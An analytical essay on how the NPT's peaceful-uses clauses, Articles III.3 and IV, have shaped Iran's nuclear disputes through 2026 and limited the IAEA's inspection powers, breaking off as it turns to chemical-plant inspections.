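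The United States focused on Iran's conduct. Its general statement accused Iran of a "flagrant violation of Article III" and noted that the IAEA had twice found the country in non-compliance. After the conference, the State Department added that Iran was expanding activities with "no credible civilian justification", according to ANI's *US Expresses Regret on Failure to Get Consensus in NPT Treaty* (2026). If these charges about compliance and purpose are true, they put Iran outside Article IV under Foster's 1968 test, so the United States does not need to deny that a compliant state may enrich.

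No international court has ruled on whether Article IV covers enrichment. Amending the treaty is close to impossible, because every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, every party on the IAEA's board and a majority of all parties would have to ratify a change. Even then, it would bind only the states that had ratified it. PressTV's *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026) covers the Iranian envoy's defence of his country's nuclear rights at the General Assembly in October 2026. The headline is correct that no state can rewrite the treaty, at least as far as the amendment procedure goes.

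Review conferences could agree on an interpretation, as they did when they added Article III to the conditions in 2000. But the consensus rule effectively gives each state a veto, according to IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. States that want a right to enrichment block any text that restricts it, and suppliers block any text that affirms it. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Goodman, who took part in every review cycle from 1995, considers these debates "both bitter and pointless". In his experience, the only text on the subject that can win consensus repeats the treaty's words without explaining them.

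## What did Iran gain by relying on Article IV?

Iran has invoked Article IV more persistently than any other state. Since 2002 its governments have cited the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in disputes with the IAEA's board, the Security Council and the United States. This won Iran diplomatic support and some of the wording of the 2015 nuclear deal, but it never stopped a resolution, a sanction or an air strike. When other governments made concessions on enrichment, Iran's working centrifuges probably influenced them more than its legal argument did.

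### The disclosures of 2002 and the first finding

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that it was entitled to both. It had a fair case on Natanz, because the rules it then followed required it to tell the IAEA about a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and Natanz did not yet hold any.

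Inspectors then found that Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it. Iran had also tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran, which it at first denied. Both acts violated its safeguards agreement, whether or not Article IV covers enrichment.

Britain, France and Germany tried to settle the matter by negotiation. In a November 2004 agreement in Paris, Iran suspended enrichment, and the three governments recognised its rights under the NPT and accepted that the suspension was voluntary. These concessions were Iran's first clear gain from Article IV. A state that suspends an activity voluntarily can resume it without breaking a promise, and in August 2005 Iran restarted the plant at Isfahan that turns uranium into the gas used in centrifuges.

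The following month the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, with Russia and China abstaining. The board based its finding on what Iran had failed to report and did not claim that enrichment was unlawful. Iran responded by citing Article IV, which addressed the legality of enrichment but not the reporting failures.

### How the Security Council overrode the clause

The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. That July, the Council adopted resolution 1696. Its preamble used the treaty's own words to recall the right of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy, but the resolution demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research.

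The Security Council could require Iran to suspend enrichment because, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. Lawyers usually cite Article 103 as the rule that overrode Article IV, but the Council hardly needed it against Iran itself. The NPT allows states to enrich uranium but does not require them to, so Iran could obey the Council without breaking the NPT.

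Article 103 of the UN Charter mattered more for Iran's suppliers. They had undertaken in Article IV.2 to facilitate the exchange of nuclear equipment, but in resolution 1737 of December 2006 the Security Council prohibited them from selling Iran most of what an enrichment programme needs. If the duty to facilitate covered such sales at all, the two duties conflicted, and Article 103 required the suppliers to follow the resolution.

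Libya had made a similar argument in 1992. The Council had ordered it to surrender two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, but Libya claimed that a treaty on aircraft sabotage allowed it to try them at home. The International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya's treaty right while the case was pending, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to override that right. The parties dropped the case in 2003 without a final ruling.

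Iran objected that the Council had exceeded its powers. The objection has some substance, because the Council normally determines that a threat to the peace exists before it gives binding orders, and resolution 1696 contains no such explicit determination. But no court can review a Council resolution simply because the state it targets asks, so Iran had no court where it could bring the objection.

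Article IV may have influenced the form of the Council's demands. The Council only ever told Iran to suspend enrichment, which implies that it might one day resume. Resolution 1737 also exempted equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, which allowed Russia to finish the power station at Bushehr. The exemption protected the part of Iran's programme that few governments considered dangerous, but Russia's commercial interest in the project explains the exemption at least as well as Article IV does.

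Iran did not suspend enrichment. It had run a test chain of 164 centrifuges in early 2006, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000, while the UN Security Council added further rounds of sanctions.

### The wording and the numbers of the 2015 deal

By 2013 the United States had stopped insisting that Iran dismantle all its uranium enrichment. The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, let Iran enrich within limits. For ten years it could run no more than 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge. For fifteen years it could enrich only to 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material, and do no enrichment at Fordow, a plant built inside a mountain.

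In the deal's preamble, the parties also promised that implementation would let Iran "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the NPT, in line with its obligations. The negotiators wrote "nuclear energy" and left out "enrichment", which let each side describe the result differently at home. They had used nearly the same wording in the 2013 interim agreement. Iran's president said then that the world had recognised his country's right to enrich, and the American secretary of state denied this.

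The second promise, which was more important to Iran, was that the other parties would treat its programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT once it had carried out the deal. This postponed Article IV's ban on discrimination until Iran had restored confidence. The parties added that nothing in the deal set a precedent for other states or for rights under the NPT, so the deal did not resolve the argument over what Article IV covers.

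Iran probably would not have obtained the same terms if it had made the same legal argument but had no centrifuges. It had cited the same right in 2005, when the Europeans offered help with power reactors if it stopped making fuel. By 2015, it had more centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, sanctions were costing it more, and fear of war had grown. Article IV let Iran present a compromise as an application of the law rather than a surrender, and its negotiators may have needed that to win support for the limits in Tehran.

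### The American withdrawal and enrichment to 60 per cent

President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Article IV gave Iran no remedy, because the NPT does not oblige a party to buy another party's oil and does not name a court to hear disputes.

Iran never won a court order under Article IV, but it did win one against the United States under a 1955 friendship and commerce treaty, which gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to let medicines, food and parts for the safety of civil aircraft reach Iran. The United States announced the same day that it was leaving the treaty.

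In July 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits, citing a paragraph that allowed a party to stop meeting its commitments if others had not met theirs. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Reaching that level takes well over nine-tenths of the separation work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium.

According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the IAEA estimates that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. At 60 per cent, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb.

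### The second finding and the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance and, as in 2005, the finding concerned undeclared material. Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts that the agency had been investigating them since 2018. The board did not base its finding on the 60 per cent enrichment, which Iran had declared and inspectors had measured.

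Israel began bombing the next day, 13 June, and the United States soon joined in. Gokmen reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, later said his inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared Iranian facility on the day the bombing began. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The plants were under safeguards, and Iran belonged to the NPT, as did the United States, a nuclear-weapon state, but Israel has never joined the treaty.

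Article IV did not help Iran against the strikes either. It is a rule for interpreting the NPT, and the attackers did not claim that the NPT authorised them. The UN Charter governs the bombing of another country, and its ban on force protects nuclear and non-nuclear sites equally. Arms Control Today calls the strikes illegal for reasons that do not depend on Article IV.

Iran complained that the IAEA had failed to condemn the attacks, and it suspended cooperation with the agency under a law its parliament passed later that month.

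### The disputed return of UN sanctions

In 2015 the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran through resolution 2231, which included an unusual procedure called snapback. Any participant in the nuclear deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The veto, which normally lets a permanent member protect an accused state, therefore favored the accusers.

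Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, and the Council did not vote to continue the relief. The three governments and the United States hold that the earlier resolutions therefore came back into force at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China reject this. They argue that the notice was void because the Europeans had broken their own economic promises and skipped the deal's disputes procedure, and that resolution 2231 expired on schedule that October.

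The dispute over snapback matters for Article IV because the restored resolutions demand that Iran suspend all enrichment. The NPT sets no maximum enrichment level, as Iran points out, but if the Europeans are right about snapback, Iran has been under a binding order not to enrich at all since September 2025.

### The review conference of May 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. The NPT review conference opened in New York less than three weeks later. It was the one meeting where Iran could make its case to nearly all the treaty's parties, and the consensus rule let Iran block any text.

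The conference failed partly over one sentence about Iran. An early draft had contained long passages on Iran's non-compliance and on the attacks against its facilities. One bracketed paragraph replaced them all, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The paragraph, quoted in full in Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), called for a prompt return to compliance with safeguards and stressed that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

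*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to a vote. Elbahtimy thinks other unresolved differences could also have blocked the draft.

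The sentence repeated what Iran had already promised in Article II and did not concern Article IV. Within four weeks, Iran reaffirmed nearly the same promise in an agreement with the United States. In New York, it refused to be the only state named in a document that no longer mentioned the bombing. Iran used the consensus rule to keep the unwelcome sentence out of a political document, but it did not get the conference to condemn the attacks, which it had wanted more.

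### The June memorandum

Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June 2026 to end the war and begin 60 days of nuclear talks. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces the memorandum's 14 paragraphs. In paragraph 8, Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The parties agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched stock, at a minimum by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. They also agreed "to discuss the issue of enrichment" and other matters relating to Iran's "nuclear needs".

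The memorandum does not mention the NPT, Article IV or any right to nuclear energy or enrichment. In 2004 and 2015, Iran had obtained an explicit reference to its rights before accepting restraint. In 2026, after two bombing campaigns, it settled for a promise to discuss needs. A short document meant to stop a war may leave out principles that a final agreement would contain, so the omission proves little about Iran's legal position, but it suggests that Article IV had become less useful in bargaining.

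Iran did better on sanctions. As part of the final deal, the United States agreed to end all of them on an agreed schedule, including those under Security Council resolutions. It also listed resolutions of the IAEA's board, where it has only one of 35 votes. The parties also wanted the Security Council to endorse the final deal in a binding resolution. Iran was therefore asking the Council to guarantee a deal, after arguing for twenty years that the Council could not legitimately override its treaty rights.

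The two sides were still far apart on enrichment. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump had moved from demanding a permanent ban to suggesting a 15-year suspension, and that Iran was open to a shorter one. Under either proposal, Iran would eventually enrich again. About two weeks after the deal was announced, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and struck back. The clashes continued into July, and the agreement collapsed over control of the strait before the parties had negotiated the nuclear terms.

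### From the September referral to December 2026

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. An Iranian spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) said the alleged non-compliance was a result of the American and Israeli attacks. But the board adopted its original finding of non-compliance a day before the attacks began, so they cannot explain that finding.

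The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites give it a better answer to the later complaint about access. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and its ambassador in Vienna called safe access "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. But in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that Grossi, the agency's head, saw no current technical reason to keep inspectors away, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The agency's only inspections in the preceding quarter had been at Bushehr, which was undamaged.

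Iran's refusal weakens its claim under Article IV, because it can no longer point to working safeguards as evidence of peaceful purpose. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium remain at one site, but cannot check. It wrote in its November report that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

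The referral is unlikely to produce new sanctions, since Russia and China can veto them. Both voted for sanctions in 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges and no stock of its own of highly enriched uranium. The text of Article IV has not changed since then, so Iran's protection in the Council now comes from its relationship with Russia and China.

On 20 September, some Iranian lawmakers sent the body that sets parliament's agenda a bill to withdraw from the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Because Article IV.1 only preserves a freedom that states already had, Iran would not lose that freedom by leaving. It would lose its claim to other parties' cooperation and could no longer argue that it is a member in good standing. The Council's resolutions, if they are in force, would still bind Iran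 because it would remain a UN member.

By December the diplomacy had stalled. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* cited an unnamed source who said that the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, insisted that the uranium stay in the country, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026). His ministry's spokesman denied that the two sides were discussing limits on enrichment. An American naval blockade of Iranian ports remained in place. The Russian magazine Эксперт reported in *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США* that Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer sought any agreement. A Qatari official said the same day that mediators were still trying to revive the talks.

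### Why other states fared differently

Japan has enriched uranium for decades and holds tens of tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, yet no one has taken it to the Security Council. Western governments usually say this is because Japan declares its material and inspectors can verify it. Iran and many non-aligned states attribute it to American protection. Japan has both a clean record and American protection, so its case cannot show which explanation is right.

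Brazil is a better test. Its navy ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, and in 2004 it screened the centrifuges at its Resende plant from inspectors, who eventually settled for a partial view. It has never accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. The United States has pressed Brazil on these points but never tried to close the plant. Being a US ally may have helped Brazil, although it has often opposed Washington on nuclear matters and voted against sanctions on Iran in 2010. Compliance explains more of the difference, because Brazil did its secret work before it had accepted safeguards on its whole programme, whereas Iran's safeguards agreement had been in force since 1974.

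South Korea, an American ally, fits the alliance explanation. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The quantities were tiny, and South Korea had reported the work itself, so its case is not equal to Iran's. Still, both countries had enriched uranium without declaring it, and a year later the board formally found Iran, an American adversary, in non-compliance.

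Iraq received the strongest endorsement. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the attack in resolution 487. It recognised Iraq's "inalienable sovereign right" to a peaceful nuclear programme and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour even though Israel was its partner, at a time when the IAEA had reported no violation by Iraq. This vote supports the compliance explanation. The endorsement had little practical effect, because Israel paid no compensation and the Council imposed no penalty. It also looked less justified after inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991. When Iran's plants were bombed in June 2025, the Council adopted no comparable resolution, and the United States could have vetoed one.

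The United Arab Emirates took the opposite course from Iran, promising in a 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. A South Korean consortium then built four power reactors there, while Iran, after decades of insisting on its right to enrich, has one large power station in operation. The Emirates did not abandon the principle entirely, since the agreement lets them ask for new terms if the United States gives another state in the region a more favourable deal.

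Iran's compliance record explains how its troubles began better than its alliances do. Both findings against Iran rested on undeclared material, and Japan and Brazil never gave the board equivalent grounds. Alliances better explain how severely governments respond, as South Korea's rebuke and the changed votes of Russia and China indicate. The compliance explanation fits least well with the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal in 2018. Iran was then within the deal's limits and under the closest inspection it had ever accepted, but it still lost most of the economic benefits.

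## Have the clauses kept inspection bodies from gaining power?

Iran invoked Article IV against other governments and the Security Council, whose powers do not come from the NPT. Inspection bodies are easier to limit because the parties could set the limits in the same treaties that gave these bodies their powers. The IAEA may check a state's entire civilian nuclear programme only because the state accepted this under Article III of the NPT, and the OPCW exists only because governments agreed to the CWC.

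Both bodies have gained power despite the clauses. The general promises not to hamper industry never blocked an expansion by themselves. Detailed rules based on those promises and each state's freedom to refuse new obligations restrained inspectors much more.

### How Article III.3 became a rulebook

Article III.3 requires safeguards that avoid hampering a state's development, but it does not specify how many inspectors may come, how often, or which rooms they may enter. In April 1970 the IAEA's board set up a committee to settle these questions in a model agreement for states without nuclear weapons. The board approved the result in 1971, and the agency issued a corrected text in 1972. The document is titled *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, but specialists call it by its number, INFCIRC/153.

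Paragraph 4 repeats the non-hampering clause almost word for word. It adds that safeguards must avoid "undue interference" in the running of facilities and must fit the prudent management of a nuclear plant. The next four paragraphs of the IAEA text are more specific:

- Under paragraph 5, the agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets.
- Under paragraph 6, it should follow the flow of nuclear material with instruments at "certain strategic points", and concentrate on the stages closest to weapons material.
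- Under paragraph 7, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the agency verifies them, partly with its own measurements.
- Under paragraph 8, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can have inspectors read sensitive design documents on its own premises.

Later paragraphs turn these principles into limits that a plant manager can check. On a routine visit, inspectors may see the plant's records but may enter only the strategic points that the state and the agency agreed in advance. A state may turn down an individual inspector, but the board can take up the matter if the state keeps refusing.

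The agreement also limits routine inspection. A power reactor can receive at most one-sixth of a "man-year" of inspection annually, which is 50 working days under the agreement's definition. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the ceiling is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E measures the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is greater. For plutonium, E is the weight in kilograms. A plant that handles 400 kilograms a year can receive up to 600 inspector-days, and quadrupling the plutonium to 1,600 kilograms only doubles the ceiling to 1,200.

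The model agreement also provides a remedy that the NPT lacks. If a state and the agency disagree about what the agreement means, either can take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. A state could ask the tribunal whether inspectors had interfered unduly, but the tribunal cannot review the board's most important finding, that the agency is unable to rule out diversion. In the major disputes, governments have argued their case before the board rather than go to arbitration.

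### Whose fears produced the limits

West Germany did the most to obtain these limits, and Japan did nearly as much. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* records the demands that German diplomats took to Washington in 1969, before their government signed the NPT. The diplomats wanted American support for their interpretations of the treaty, including that controls would stay within its purpose and that research would remain free. They also called it vital that the United States place its civilian plants under safeguards, so that German companies would not suffer "competitive disadvantages".

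Japan also worried about equality. In 1969 it argued for the same treatment as the nuclear powers, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012). When the United States resisted, Japan asked instead for the same treatment as members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, which already had its own inspectors.

Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, recalled soon afterwards in *Safeguards* (1971) that the committee had met 82 times. He valued the agreed strategic points, the ceilings and the rule of minimum information as guarantees against undue interference. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wrote in the same collection that safeguards should not resemble "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". He wanted inspectors to treat each part of the fuel cycle as a closed block and measure what went in and out, so that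 companies could keep the methods they used inside it secret.

Earlier IAEA rules help test whether Article III.3 caused these limits. David Fischer, a former assistant director general of the agency, compared its successive systems in the IAEA Bulletin (1997). Under the 1961 rules, the agency needed a government's consent to each inspector and had to give a week's notice of a routine visit. The government also chose the inspector's route and means of travel. The NPT did not yet exist, so Article III.3 cannot explain the limits in the 1961 rules. Fischer attributes them to mistrust of foreign inspectors, especially in countries that had just become independent.

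The rules of 1965 to 1968 set no limit on where inspectors could go inside a plant and allowed them to inspect larger reactors at any time. Fischer recalls that once the leading industrial states without nuclear weapons realised they would have to accept safeguards on everything, they thought these rules restricted inspectors too little. The 1971 model then restricted inspectors' access and cut the maximum number of inspections.

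The limits tightened after governments wrote Article III.3, but the clause may not have been the cause, because the inspected industries changed at the same time. The older rules mainly covered individual plants and shipments of fuel, while the new ones would cover every civilian plant in West Germany and Japan. Ungerer reports that states with large nuclear industries made ratification depend on a satisfactory agreement. West Germany completed its ratification only in 1975, and Japan in 1976. Their power to stay out of the treaty probably mattered more than Article III.3, although the clause let them present their demands as a way of carrying out the treaty.

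Other governments had different reasons for wanting light inspection. Ungerer describes a group of non-signatories, joined by some developing countries, that mainly wanted to avoid paying for it. The Soviet governor on the board praised the new procedures because they took "full account of the sovereign rights of States". Concerns about cost and sovereignty would have limited inspection somewhat even if no one had worried about industrial secrets.

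### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. During the 1980s inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, usually twice a year, to check the fuel of its research reactors. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the centre, using large electromagnets, a method that American engineers had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. Iraq was also building production plants elsewhere, and it declared neither these plants nor the enrichment work at Tuwaitha.

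The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and gave IAEA inspectors access to any site. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The board found Iraq in non-compliance the following month.

The 1971 rules are partly to blame. They confined routine inspections to agreed points, so an inspector at Tuwaitha had no right to walk into the building next door. They also tied the amount of inspection to the amount of declared material, which sent most inspectors to countries such as West Germany and Japan. Fischer coined "mufomania" for the agency's preoccupation with "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount in a plant's records and the amount inspectors measure. He thought years of argument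 over whether inspectors could account for every bit of plutonium in a large German or Japanese plant distracted everyone from Iraq.

But Fischer denies that the model agreement limited the agency to declared material. The agreement requires safeguards on *all* nuclear material in peaceful use, and it allows "special inspections" at additional places when the agency considers a state's information inadequate. The agency normally needs the state's consent, but the board can call for access without delay if it decides that action is essential and urgent. The agency hardly ever used this power. Fischer writes that the agreement's drafters knew a state might build secret plants, and that they expected national intelligence services to discover them and prompt special inspections.

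No such warning came in Iraq's case, because foreign intelligence services had missed most of the programme too. A right to go anywhere is of limited use to inspectors who don't know where to look, although at Tuwaitha they would only have had to walk a short distance. The working rules derived from Article III.3 made the failure more likely, but poor intelligence and the agency's caution contributed at least as much. Fischer thought there was no prospect in 1971 that governments would let inspectors roam freely, whatever the treaty said about hampering.

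### The Additional Protocol and the states that refused it

The agency first tried to make fuller use of its existing powers. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and asked states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two North Korean sites that American satellites had helped identify. North Korea refused, and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT.

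Other measures needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a text that each state can add to its safeguards agreement. *Additional Protocol* (2021), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the protocol's aim as assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Besides nuclear material, states that accept the protocol must report on such things as uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. If Iraq had been under such a protocol, an inspector at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the other buildings.

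The non-hampering clause did not prevent these new powers. The drafters repeated it in the protocol's preamble and turned it into conditions on how the powers could be used. Inspectors may not check a state's additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and must normally be trying to resolve a question or confirm that there is no undeclared activity. Under a procedure called managed access, a company can cover equipment or restrict a visit to protect its secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve.

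The protocol is voluntary because each safeguards agreement is a contract between the agency and a state, and the model agreement requires both to consent to any amendment. The board can approve a better text but cannot impose it. An NPT amendment would have been even harder to pass. According to a draft final document from an NPT review conference, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, accepting the protocol is "the sovereign decision of any State", and the protocol is binding only once it is in force.

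Most states have accepted the Additional Protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47, including Algeria, had only the agreement. The IAEA's board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists no date of entry into force.

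The protocol also affects what the agency can say about a country. An IAEA account reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that the agency concluded that *all* nuclear material in 75 of the 137 states had remained in peaceful use in 2024. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

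Brazil and Argentina are the most important holdouts with enrichment technology, apart from Iran, which applied the protocol provisionally for some years and then stopped. Brazil argues that a voluntary measure should not become a standard for everyone. In its 2008 defence strategy, it added that it would accept no further NPT obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. It also has secrets to protect at its Resende plant, since its navy developed the centrifuges and wants enriched uranium for a submarine. Franceschini (2012), in *The NPT Review Process and Strengthening the Treaty*, considers Brazil's nuclear infrastructure physically "not too distant" from Iran's, though he calls its recent non-proliferation record impeccable.

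Argentina's position depends largely on Brazil's. Since 1991 the two countries have inspected each other's plants through a joint agency, and they share a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Argentina has at times seemed more willing to sign the protocol, but has not wanted to sign without Brazil. Both countries also argue that mutual inspection already gives the assurance the protocol is meant to provide.

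Peaceful-uses clauses play a small part in these refusals. Brazil could reject the protocol even without Articles III.3 and IV of the NPT, because no rule requires it to sign. South Africa agrees that signing is voluntary, although it has had a protocol since 2002 and wants every state to join.

A smaller reform also needed each state's consent. States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most inspection rules. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. The IAEA reports that 15 states still had the original text after 2024. These states have little or no nuclear industry, so the need for consent, and perhaps slow ministries, explains the delay better than concern about hampering industry does.

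### The dispute over the state-level concept

The agency also changed its practice without asking for new powers. Inspectors used to apply much the same checks to every plant of a given type. Under the "state-level concept", which the agency developed during the 2000s, analysts consider a country as a whole. They identify the ways it could get material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and plan inspections to cover the most plausible. Inspectors might then make fewer routine visits than before to a country that has several reactors but cannot reprocess their fuel, and ask more questions of one with a research programme in reprocessing.

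Russia led the opposition from 2012, with support from Brazil, Argentina, Iran and others. The critics suspected that the agency would treat states differently on political grounds and rely on intelligence from Western governments that the accused state could not examine. They also complained that the secretariat had developed the idea without a clear mandate from member states. In 2012 the agency's General Conference, in which all members sit, asked for an explanation.

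The agency replied with two reports, in 2013 and 2014. It listed the factors it would consider, such as a state's fuel cycle and technical abilities, and left out general judgements about a government's character. It also assured states that the concept created no new rights or obligations for either side. The General Conference welcomed the clarifications, and the agency continued. By the end of the decade it had written state-level plans for more than 130 countries.

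Both sides could cite the model agreement. Paragraph 81, which governs how much inspection a facility receives below the ceiling, listed the characteristics of a state's fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting as criteria. The agency could therefore argue that governments had accepted in 1971 that states could be treated differently. Russia and Brazil could answer that equal treatment had been one aim of the negotiation. Imai had asked for criteria that were "objective, scientific and uniformly applied", and industrial states had rejected the 1960s rules because they left too much to the secretariat's discretion.

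The critics won written limits on the agency's discretion but did not stop the change. They argued mostly about impartiality and who had authorised the concept, and seldom claimed that it would hamper their nuclear industries. That claim would have been hard to make, since the concept was partly meant to save money on routine visits to states with a clean record. The dispute is therefore better evidence of mistrust between Russia and the West than of the force of Article III.3.

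### Proposals to limit who makes nuclear fuel

Article IV had a clearer effect when governments tried to restrict fuel-making itself. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, suggested that states put enrichment and reprocessing under multinational control. In February 2004 President Bush offered reliable fuel supplies to states that gave up making their own fuel and accepted stricter inspections. ElBaradei then called for a five-year moratorium on new plants, and in February 2005 an IAEA expert group published a study of ways for several countries to share ownership of a plant.

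Many governments saw these ideas as a second NPT, in which some states could make fuel and the rest could only buy it. Goodman recalls a suspicion that the American offer was meant to take away a right. The non-aligned states objected most loudly, citing Article IV. Franceschini thinks many of them cared less about the technology than about having their rights recognized and being treated with dignity by the West. Japan, which was about to start a large reprocessing plant, opposed a moratorium too.

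Commercial interest explains part of the resistance. Australia, Canada and South Africa mined uranium and might one day want to sell it in enriched form at a higher price. Even without Article IV, they would have had reason to refuse Bush's offer. But the article gave uranium exporters, Iran and countries with no nuclear plans a common argument, and their objections changed what the sponsors asked for. In 2006 the United States began a fuel partnership under which most countries would have relied on a few suppliers. The principles that partners signed in 2007 included a statement that they would not give up any rights.

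Only the most modest proposal survived. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered 50 million dollars towards a reserve of low-enriched uranium under IAEA control, if governments gave twice as much. A state with a full safeguards agreement and no unresolved questions about its compliance could buy from this "fuel bank" if a political dispute cut off its normal supply.

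The board approved the bank in December 2010 with no votes against and several abstentions. Under its decision, every state kept the right to build or expand its own fuel production, and buyers would not have to renounce enrichment. Kazakhstan agreed to host the bank, which received its uranium in 2019.

The IAEA fuel bank is the best evidence that a peaceful-uses clause kept a treaty body from gaining power. The original proposals would have given the IAEA or a group of suppliers some control over who could enrich uranium, but the final version only gave the agency a store of fuel. Supporters of restriction gave up a lot to reach agreement, because a fuel bank that doesn't require states to renounce enrichment gives a state such as Iran little reason to stop enriching. However, the restraint came from the savings clause in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects a specific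 freedom that states could defend. The more general duty to avoid hampering development contributed much less.

### Chemical plants and the 2018 vote

The CWC's negotiators could draw on the IAEA's experience. Chemical companies were involved from early on, taking part in practice inspections and helping governments write the rules. They mainly feared revealing their recipes and process conditions, which a trained visitor might infer from a plant's layout or a sample.

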